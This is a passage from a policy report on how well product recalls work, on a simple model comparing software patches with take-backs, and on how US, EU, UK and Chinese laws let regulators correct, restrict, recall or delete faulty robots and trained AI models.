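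Recalls of household products are much less effective. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives the CPSC's overall correction rate as 65 per cent for 865 closed cases, but that includes makers' and shops' unsold stock, which is easy to retrieve. For products already in consumers' hands, the rate was below 10 per cent, according to Kids In Danger's *Two Days at CPSC Talking About Recall Effectiveness and Agency Priorities* (2017). The true average was probably lower still, because recalls with poor returns tend to stay open longer and so were missing from the data.

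Kids In Danger, a US campaign group, later analysed the recall plans that companies had agreed with the CPSC for children's products. According to its *New KID Reports Show Urgent Improvements Needed in the Children's Product Recall* (2024), companies had recovered only 22 per cent of the products held by consumers. The two figures cover different products, so they do not show that recalls improved.

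Low rates can also understate how well a recall worked. According to GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), the CPSC does not count a recalled toy as corrected if its owner hears about the recall and throws the toy away, even though the owner is then safe. This probably matters less for a pool vacuum that cost $500 to $700, because its owner has a good reason to claim the free replacement.

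Wybotics has another advantage because it sold the vacuums only online and is contacting all known buyers directly, which the CPSC's staff found works best. Persistence also helps: GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024) reports that car makers replaced almost 80 per cent of the dangerous Takata air bags, which had killed 27 people in the United States, but only after contacting owners at least once a month and offering loan cars and mobile repairs.

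### Comparing a patch with a take-back

A simple formula shows how much these rates matter:

expected harm per year = *N* × *p* × (1 − *c* × *e*)

*N* is the number of machines, and *p* is the chance that an unrepaired machine causes harm in a year. *c* is the share of machines that get the remedy, and *e* is the remedy's effectiveness, the fraction of the risk that it removes from each of those machines.

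Suppose there are 5,000 machines and *p* is 0.002. Without a remedy, they would cause 10 cases of harm a year. If a patch reaches 60 per cent of them and removes 90 per cent of the risk, the total falls to 10 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9), or 4.6 cases. The table compares this with other responses. It assumes that a machine the maker has taken back can no longer harm anyone, so *e* is 1.

| Response | Share reached (*c*) | Effectiveness (*e*) | Cases a year |
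|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that reaches some owners | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Patch that reaches the whole fleet | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Take-back at the 2018–2022 rate for car recalls | 0.621 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Take-back at the rate for children's products | 0.22 | 1 | 7.8 |

The take-back removes all the risk from each machine it recovers, but if it recovers machines at the rate for children's products, it leaves almost eight times as much harm as the patch that reaches the whole fleet. To do better than that patch, a take-back would have to recover more than 90 per cent of the machines, which is probably realistic only for a company that owns its fleet.

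A take-back can prevent more accidents than a weak patch. A firmware warning that reached every machine but prevented only one accident in five would leave 8 cases a year, slightly more than would remain after a take-back that reached 22 per cent of owners. If the fault is in the battery, a patch might prevent almost no accidents, so even a take-back that few owners respond to would be better.

The assumed rate of harm is plausible for the pool vacuums. Ten reports from about 5,000 machines, most in use for one and a half to three years, suggest a rate of roughly 0.001 per machine per year. That is half the assumed rate, but owners may not have reported every case.

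The formula treats all machines alike, but owners will differ in how they use them. If half the people who never returned their machines had stopped using them, the 7.8 cases would fall to 3.9. If the people who ignored the recall were also careless about charging, the figure would rise. A replacement also carries some risk. If the new model causes harm at a tenth of the old rate, *e* is 0.9 for the take-back, the same as for the patch.

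At 10 cases a year, each month without a remedy also adds nearly one case, unless owners follow the instruction to stop using the machine.

### Deleting the model

Scrapping a robot destroys only one copy of its software. The FTC, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, has used a separate remedy for learned software, requiring companies to delete the trained models.

In 2017, Everalbum added a feature to its photo storage app that used facial recognition to organise users' photos. The FTC alleged that the company had used people's photos without proper consent and had kept the photos of users who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those users' photos and the face data of people who had not consented, according to JOLT Digest. It also had to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" from its users' biometric information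 (order quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2021).

World Privacy Forum's *FTC Proposes Precedent-Setting Face Recognition Settlement* quotes FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra, who wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The FTC was not trying to remove a physical danger, but its order is still useful for thinking about robots, because a network that has learned a dangerous movement is as easy to copy as one that has learned faces.

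A recalled skateboard endangers the people who ride it or stand nearby, but a company that keeps one copy of a model can install it in any number of new machines, so deletion has to extend to everyone who received the model. Skadden's *Proposed FTC Order Suggests Blueprint for AI Adoption* (2024) describes a 2023 case about facial recognition in the shops of Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain. The proposed order gave the company 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them, and 60 days to notify others who had received the material. The FTC also required Rite Aid to direct those recipients to delete it.

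Deletion is harder to prove than destruction, because an inspector can look at a crushed robot but nobody can inspect every place where a backup might be. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that Everalbum had to file a compliance report after a year, and that the FTC said it would make the report public. Such a report depends heavily on how thoroughly the company has searched its own systems. A company that keeps the training data can also train a similar model again, so an order to delete only the model may achieve little.

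For a robot, the phrase "in whole or in part" would probably also cover edited versions, such as those made with VLA-Forget, which keeps the original weights. If no other copies existed, deleting the original and the edited versions would remove the unwanted behaviour more reliably than unlearning does. The robot's hardware could be used again with a different model. But the company would lose every useful skill the network had learned and the version it might need for a rollback. Investigators and engineers would also lose the original network for replays and tests. An order about a dangerous robot might therefore need to let an independent laboratory keep one sealed copy.

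## Legal powers to order a fix, a restriction, a recall or destruction

The FTC could require Everalbum to delete its models because it had accused the company of deceiving users. Physical safety regulators more often tell companies to repair, restrict or recall their products. Legislators wrote many of these powers with faulty parts in mind, and the laws differ in who must act first and how much a company must do to show that its repair worked.

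### Who has to act first

In the United States, a vehicle maker usually has to act before the regulator, NHTSA, does. NHTSA's regulation *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) gives the maker five working days to send the agency a Part 573 report once the maker decides that a product has a safety defect.

The five days run from the maker's decision, which may come long after the first incident. Waymo met the deadline for its June recall over freeway construction zones, but it reported 25 days after seven of its cars had driven into closed lanes. NHTSA can seek a penalty if a maker unreasonably delays the decision.

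The first report only has to name the maker, identify the affected products and describe the defect and its risk. The history of the problem and the plan for a remedy can follow once the maker has confirmed them, so a recall can begin before anyone knows how to repair the fault.

NHTSA can press for the missing plan, but it does not always do so. It demanded an amended report when Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads without describing a final remedy. Five weeks later, Waymo's remedy for construction zones was also unfinished, but NHTSA's letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), contains no such demand. The letter includes Waymo's plan to update the software to detect construction zones and avoid entering them, but not how the update would do this, so NHTSA apparently accepts a statement of intent at this stage.

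If a maker denies that a defect exists, NHTSA can investigate and make an initial decision itself. It must then send the maker the information behind the decision and publish a notice, according to Counsel Stack's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a copy of part of the statute. After hearing from the maker and other interested people, NHTSA can make a final decision and order a recall.

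Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to act immediately once they have reason to think a system breaks the Act's requirements. They must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. These duties do not apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts and medical devices.

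### Repair, replacement or refund

Under section 30120 of the U.S. Code, a US vehicle maker can choose to repair a defective vehicle, replace it, or refund its price less depreciation. If the maker chooses repair but does not repair the vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or refund the owner. If the vehicle is not adequately repaired within 60 days of the owner bringing it in, that counts as evidence that the maker took too long.

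This rule protects someone whose car a garage cannot fix, but it does little about a robotaxi fleet like Waymo's, because Waymo owns its cars and would be refunding itself.

NHTSA can also order a maker to speed up a recall if it finds that people might otherwise be seriously injured or killed, and that more parts suppliers or repair shops would make a faster recall possible. More suppliers or shops would not help a company that does not yet know why its software steers vehicles into closed lanes.

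The U.S. Code's *Notification procedures* requires the notice to owners to describe the defect clearly, assess its risk and explain how to get the free remedy. The maker does not have to tell owners how it tested the repair.

If the repair seems not to have worked, NHTSA can open a recall query, as it did over Tesla's Autopilot and Waymo's school-bus fault. A query lets NHTSA demand data about the remedy, but it does not take any vehicle off the road or oblige the maker to try again. To require further action, NHTSA can hold a hearing on whether the maker has reasonably met its duty to provide a remedy. Any interested person can apply for a hearing, so a school district presumably could. If the maker has fallen short, NHTSA must order it to take specified action. That wording seems broad enough to include new tests, although the statute does not mention them.

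Vehicles can often stay in use until they are repaired. Dealers must not hand over a new vehicle with an unrepaired defect, and rental companies must stop renting affected cars within 24 hours of receiving notice, or 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 of their vehicles. Section 30120 contains no similar rule for private owners.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, gives consumers more generous remedies. A company that recalls a product must normally offer at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement and a refund of at least the purchase price. The company may ask owners to dispose of the product only if they can do so easily and safely, and they keep their right to a refund or replacement. Future Motion's offer for its oldest Onewheels, a partial refund as store credit after disposal, would probably not have met these conditions.

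### Restricting a fleet without closing it

A regulator that issues permits can act faster than one that has to prove a defect. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that let the department limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed and operating hours, restrict the weather its cars may drive in, and require a person in the vehicle. The department's November order against Waymo was a restriction of this kind, closing only freeways to the company's driverless cars. A regulator with these powers could have ordered Waymo to stay off the road in Austin at school times, which the city's school district could only request.

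California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules for commercial service, normally requires the department to give a company 30 days' notice before acting, for example if the company has supplied misleading information or its cars pose an unreasonable risk. The department can act immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard, the company has misrepresented their safety, or their driving system is under an open NHTSA recall. The company can then request a hearing within five days, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force until then, and the hearing officer is the department's director or a staff member the director appoints.

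The recall provision might make companies slower to decide that a fault is a defect. A maker must send the DMV its defect report on the day it files the report with NHTSA, which gives the DMV a reason to suspend the maker's cars. But the DMV may suspend only the vehicles covered by the recall, and it does not have to suspend any. A company that hides a fault risks a suspension for misrepresentation, which could cover its whole fleet, as Cruise's did. The provision is therefore reasonable if the DMV uses it only for recalls without a working remedy.

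To have a targeted restriction lifted, a company must submit data describing how it has dealt with the problem. After a suspension, the affected cars must stay off the road until the DMV "has verified that the manufacturer has described" how it dealt with the problem. The DMV must also be satisfied that the company has addressed the problem, so it can reject an explanation it does not believe. The quoted words alone would let it check only that a description exists. The rules do not set a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of test miles, or require a comparison with the old software.

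California requires more before a company starts service. A maker of ordinary-sized driverless cars must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It must also describe its safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, including the risks specific to machine learning. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says companies need only describe how their evidence supports this argument, because the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". The department may consult outside experts.

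A company already operating a service needs new approval to use a new type of road, enter a new area or raise its top speed by more than 15 mph. The list does not include software patches, so a company can apparently replace a whole trained network without applying again, as long as the cars keep to the same roads and conditions.

The DMV has also changed what companies must report from their tests. Companies used to report every time a car left autonomous mode, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. The department dropped those reports because they gave little information about safety. Companies now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. If a test driver takes over from a Waymo car that is heading for a line of cones, but every part is working as designed, the company may not class the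 event as a malfunction. The DMV can request information about specific incidents, but only if it knows they happened.

Recalls have never been able to stop all owners from using their machines without the fix, but one of California's rules would do so for driverless vehicles on public roads. If someone other than the maker owns or leases the vehicle, the maker must not let it drive itself there until it has the latest validated safety and map updates. The owner can still delay an update, but can't use the driverless function on public roads in the meantime. The rule doesn't cover driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, because the person at the wheel is still driving.

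Robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, and the new rules do not change its requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in the second half of 2027, will combine permits and investigations in one national system. The transport secretary will authorise vehicles as self-driving, and a named company will be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The transport secretary can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, demand information and order a company to correct a breach. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes, without assigning blame. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent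 human drivers. A fleet could meet that standard on average and still repeat one dangerous mistake, so how well the standard prevents such mistakes will depend largely on whether the government applies it to particular situations.

### What counts as a recall, and who can order destruction

"Recall" means something different in each of these laws. For US vehicles, it can be a wireless update that leaves every car in service. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation defines it as a measure aimed at getting a product back from consumers. Under the AI Act, a recall aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it, so a company could recall a robot's software by switching it off remotely. Under the same Act, a patch that makes the system comply again is a correction, and a withdrawal keeps a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market.

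The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls work on a medical device a correction if it is done where the hospital or patient uses the device, and a removal if the device is moved elsewhere for the work. Either can be a recall. In 2013 Intuitive Surgical warned hospitals that friction in some arms of its da Vinci surgical robots could make an arm stall and then suddenly catch up with the surgeon's hand movements. Repairing such an arm in the operating theatre would be a correction, and shipping it to the factory for the same repair would be a removal. Neither term indicates how thoroughly the fault is fixed.

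Makers start most medical device recalls themselves. If a maker corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk, it must report this to the FDA within 10 working days of starting. If a device would probably cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the maker to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The FDA can then order a recall after offering the maker a hearing.

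The FDA's definitions of correction and removal both include destroying the device, but few safety laws require a company to destroy anything. The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019 explicitly empowers authorities to act, and its list of possible corrective actions includes destroying a product "or otherwise rendering it inoperable". Wiping a robot's controller might be enough to make it inoperable, and the owner could keep the motors and battery.

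The closest equivalent in US vehicle law is a rule on recalled tyres. When a maker replaces them, it must direct the shops it owns or controls to damage the recalled tyres permanently within 24 hours of receiving them, so that nobody can fit them to another vehicle. The rule exempts tyres that the maker wants to test, and regulators could copy that exemption if they ever ordered robots destroyed.

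### Rules for the update itself

Some laws regulate how a company changes its software, whether or not anyone has found a defect. UN Regulation 156, which the EU and several other markets apply to new road vehicles, requires makers to have an approved system for managing updates. They must record which software each vehicle type uses and check whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. If an update fails halfway, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. An authority can withdraw its approval from a maker that breaks these rules. The regulation mainly covers how makers prepare and deliver updates, so a maker can comply and still install a neural network that repeats the mistake the update was meant to fix.

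On 25 February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on driver assistance and wireless updates, described in CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. The notice took effect three days later and requires carmakers to test safety features and report on their updates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China announces new standards for OTA software updates in smart cars*. S&P Global's *China mandates regulatory approval for EV over-the-air updates* reports that updates related to automated driving need approval. Some updates that repair safety defects fall under the recall procedure, according to Just Auto.

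One aim of the notice was to stop makers from using updates to hide defects. In August 2025 the market regulator proposed banning this explicitly. Its draft would also forbid makers from sending out updates without first filing them and testing them thoroughly, according to Yicai's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*. The draft covers connected "new energy" vehicles, mainly electric and plug-in hybrid cars. The consultation closed on 15 September 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Notice on strengthening recall, production consistency supervision, and standardised publicity* does not record the draft's adoption. A month later the regulator was still planning a reporting system for wireless updates, according to China Daily.

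US law has no such ban, but the duty to report a defect has a similar effect, because it still applies after the maker has repaired the fault. The main difference is that advance filing lets the regulator ask for test results before the software reaches any car. Advance filing can also delay urgent fixes. Waymo began installing its school-bus hotfix six days after deciding to send it out, and a month's wait for approval would have left the faulty software on the road. A sensible rule would let makers send urgent safety fixes at once and file the evidence soon afterwards.

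In 2025, only 13 of China's 190 vehicle recalls were wireless, but they covered 1.756 million of the 6.846 million vehicles recalled, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The average wireless recall involved about 135,000 vehicles, nearly five times the average for other recalls. Makers began 55 of the 190 recalls after the market regulator urged them to.

Two further EU laws will affect robots more directly than the rules for cars. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component. An outside body must assess such components if they use machine learning and change their own behaviour. Machines must also be able to log the versions of safety software installed after sale and keep each record for five years from installation. An investigator could use this log to find out which version a robot was running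 when a fault returned.

The Machinery Regulation also makes anyone who substantially modifies a machine responsible for it as if they were its maker. A change, which can be purely digital, counts as substantial only if the maker did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that calls for new protective measures. An owner who replaced the walking software of a Unitree humanoid could fall under this rule. A maker's planned update normally would not, even if it accidentally introduced a fault, but the maker would remain responsible for the machine's safety.

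The Cyber Resilience Act covers security flaws in connected products, so it would help with weaknesses like those in Unitree's robots but not with a robot that misjudges a kerb. From 11 December 2027, makers must supply free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must send these separately from updates that change what the product does, so an owner could fix a security flaw without accepting new behaviour. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product.

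### The laws compared

The table lists the usual first step, the strongest relevant orders and the evidence that a company has to provide. It leaves out fines.

| Law | Who normally acts first | What an authority can order | Evidence of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle statute | Maker | A recall; specified action after a hearing | Description of the remedy, and counts of repaired vehicles |
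| California's permit rules | DMV | Limits on roads, weather, hours or fleet size; suspension | Data or an explanation that satisfies the DMV |
| US medical device rules | Maker | An end to distribution and use; a recall | Reports on the recall's progress |
| EU AI Act | Provider | Correction, withdrawal or recall | Compliance with the Act's requirements |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Maker | Correction, withdrawal or recall | Evidence that the product is safe |
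| EU Machinery Regulation | Maker | Correction, withdrawal or recall | Compliance with the safety requirements |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Maker | Correction, withdrawal or recall | Compliance with the security requirements |
| UN Regulation 156 | Maker | Loss of approval | Records and checks of updates |
| China's 2025 notice | Maker | Recall procedure for some updates | Tests and reports on updates |
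| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorised company | Change, suspension or loss of authorisation | Evidence that the vehicle meets the conditions of its authorisation |

### A delivery robot that repeats its fault

Suppose a company runs 500 sidewalk delivery robots whose trained network sometimes fails to stop them for people who step out of doorways. After two injuries, the company retrains the network and updates every robot. Six weeks later, a robot hits a third person in the same way.

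In the United States, the vehicle statute would probably not apply, because it covers vehicles built primarily for public streets, roads and highways. The Consumer Product Safety Commission deals mainly with products for consumers, and these robots belong to a company. The city would be best placed to stop them, by suspending the company's permit or closing streets to the robots, as happened in part of Chicago. Local rules would determine what the city must find before acting and what evidence it could demand.

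If the same company used small driverless vans on the road, it would face stronger regulators. NHTSA could open a recall query into the first repair, though the vans could keep driving during the investigation. California's DMV could stop them the same day if it found an imminent hazard, and keep them off the road until it was satisfied with the company's data.

If a national market surveillance authority in the EU found that the robots endangered people, it could use the machinery rules to order the company to correct them within a set time and, if that failed, have them withdrawn or recalled. The General Product Safety Regulation would matter only if consumers could obtain the robots, and the Cyber Resilience Act only if the fault involved security. If the network counted as high-risk under the AI Act, the authority could examine the training and test data. It could also obtain the source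 code if other ways of checking compliance had proved insufficient. No other law in the table gives such explicit access to training data.

British officials might not need the Automated Vehicles Act, which is aimed at road vehicles. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector can prohibit a business activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury, without first identifying the faulty layer of software. If an inspector finds a robot on business premises and reasonably believes it poses an imminent danger of serious injury, the same Act allows the inspector to seize it and make it harmless, by destroying it if necessary.

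The local authority that allowed the sidewalk robots onto its streets would be the most likely to stop them. China's notice on wireless updates concerns cars, so it would probably not cover a sidewalk robot. For a road vehicle that the notice did cover, the market regulator could treat the second repair as a recall. UN Regulation 156 would not apply to a sidewalk robot either, because it deals with the approval of road vehicles, and the FDA would have no role unless the robot were a medical device.

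None of these laws expressly requires proof that the old behaviour is gone. California's DMV, the UK transport secretary and an EU authority could still ask for strong evidence, because each can decide whether the company has done enough. For example, they could require the robots to pass a test with a dummy that steps out of doorways before returning to service. If the original network hit the dummy in 2 per cent of approaches, the repaired one would need about 1,500 independent approaches without a collision to show a tenfold improvement. The regulator could choose the doorways and keep them secret until the test, so that the company could not train the network on them.

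No such test can rule out every dormant behaviour in a large trained network, so a law that required complete proof that none remained would in effect ban the robot permanently. A regulator willing to let the robots return to service must accept a measured failure rate, and can limit the remaining risk by bringing them back a few at a time.
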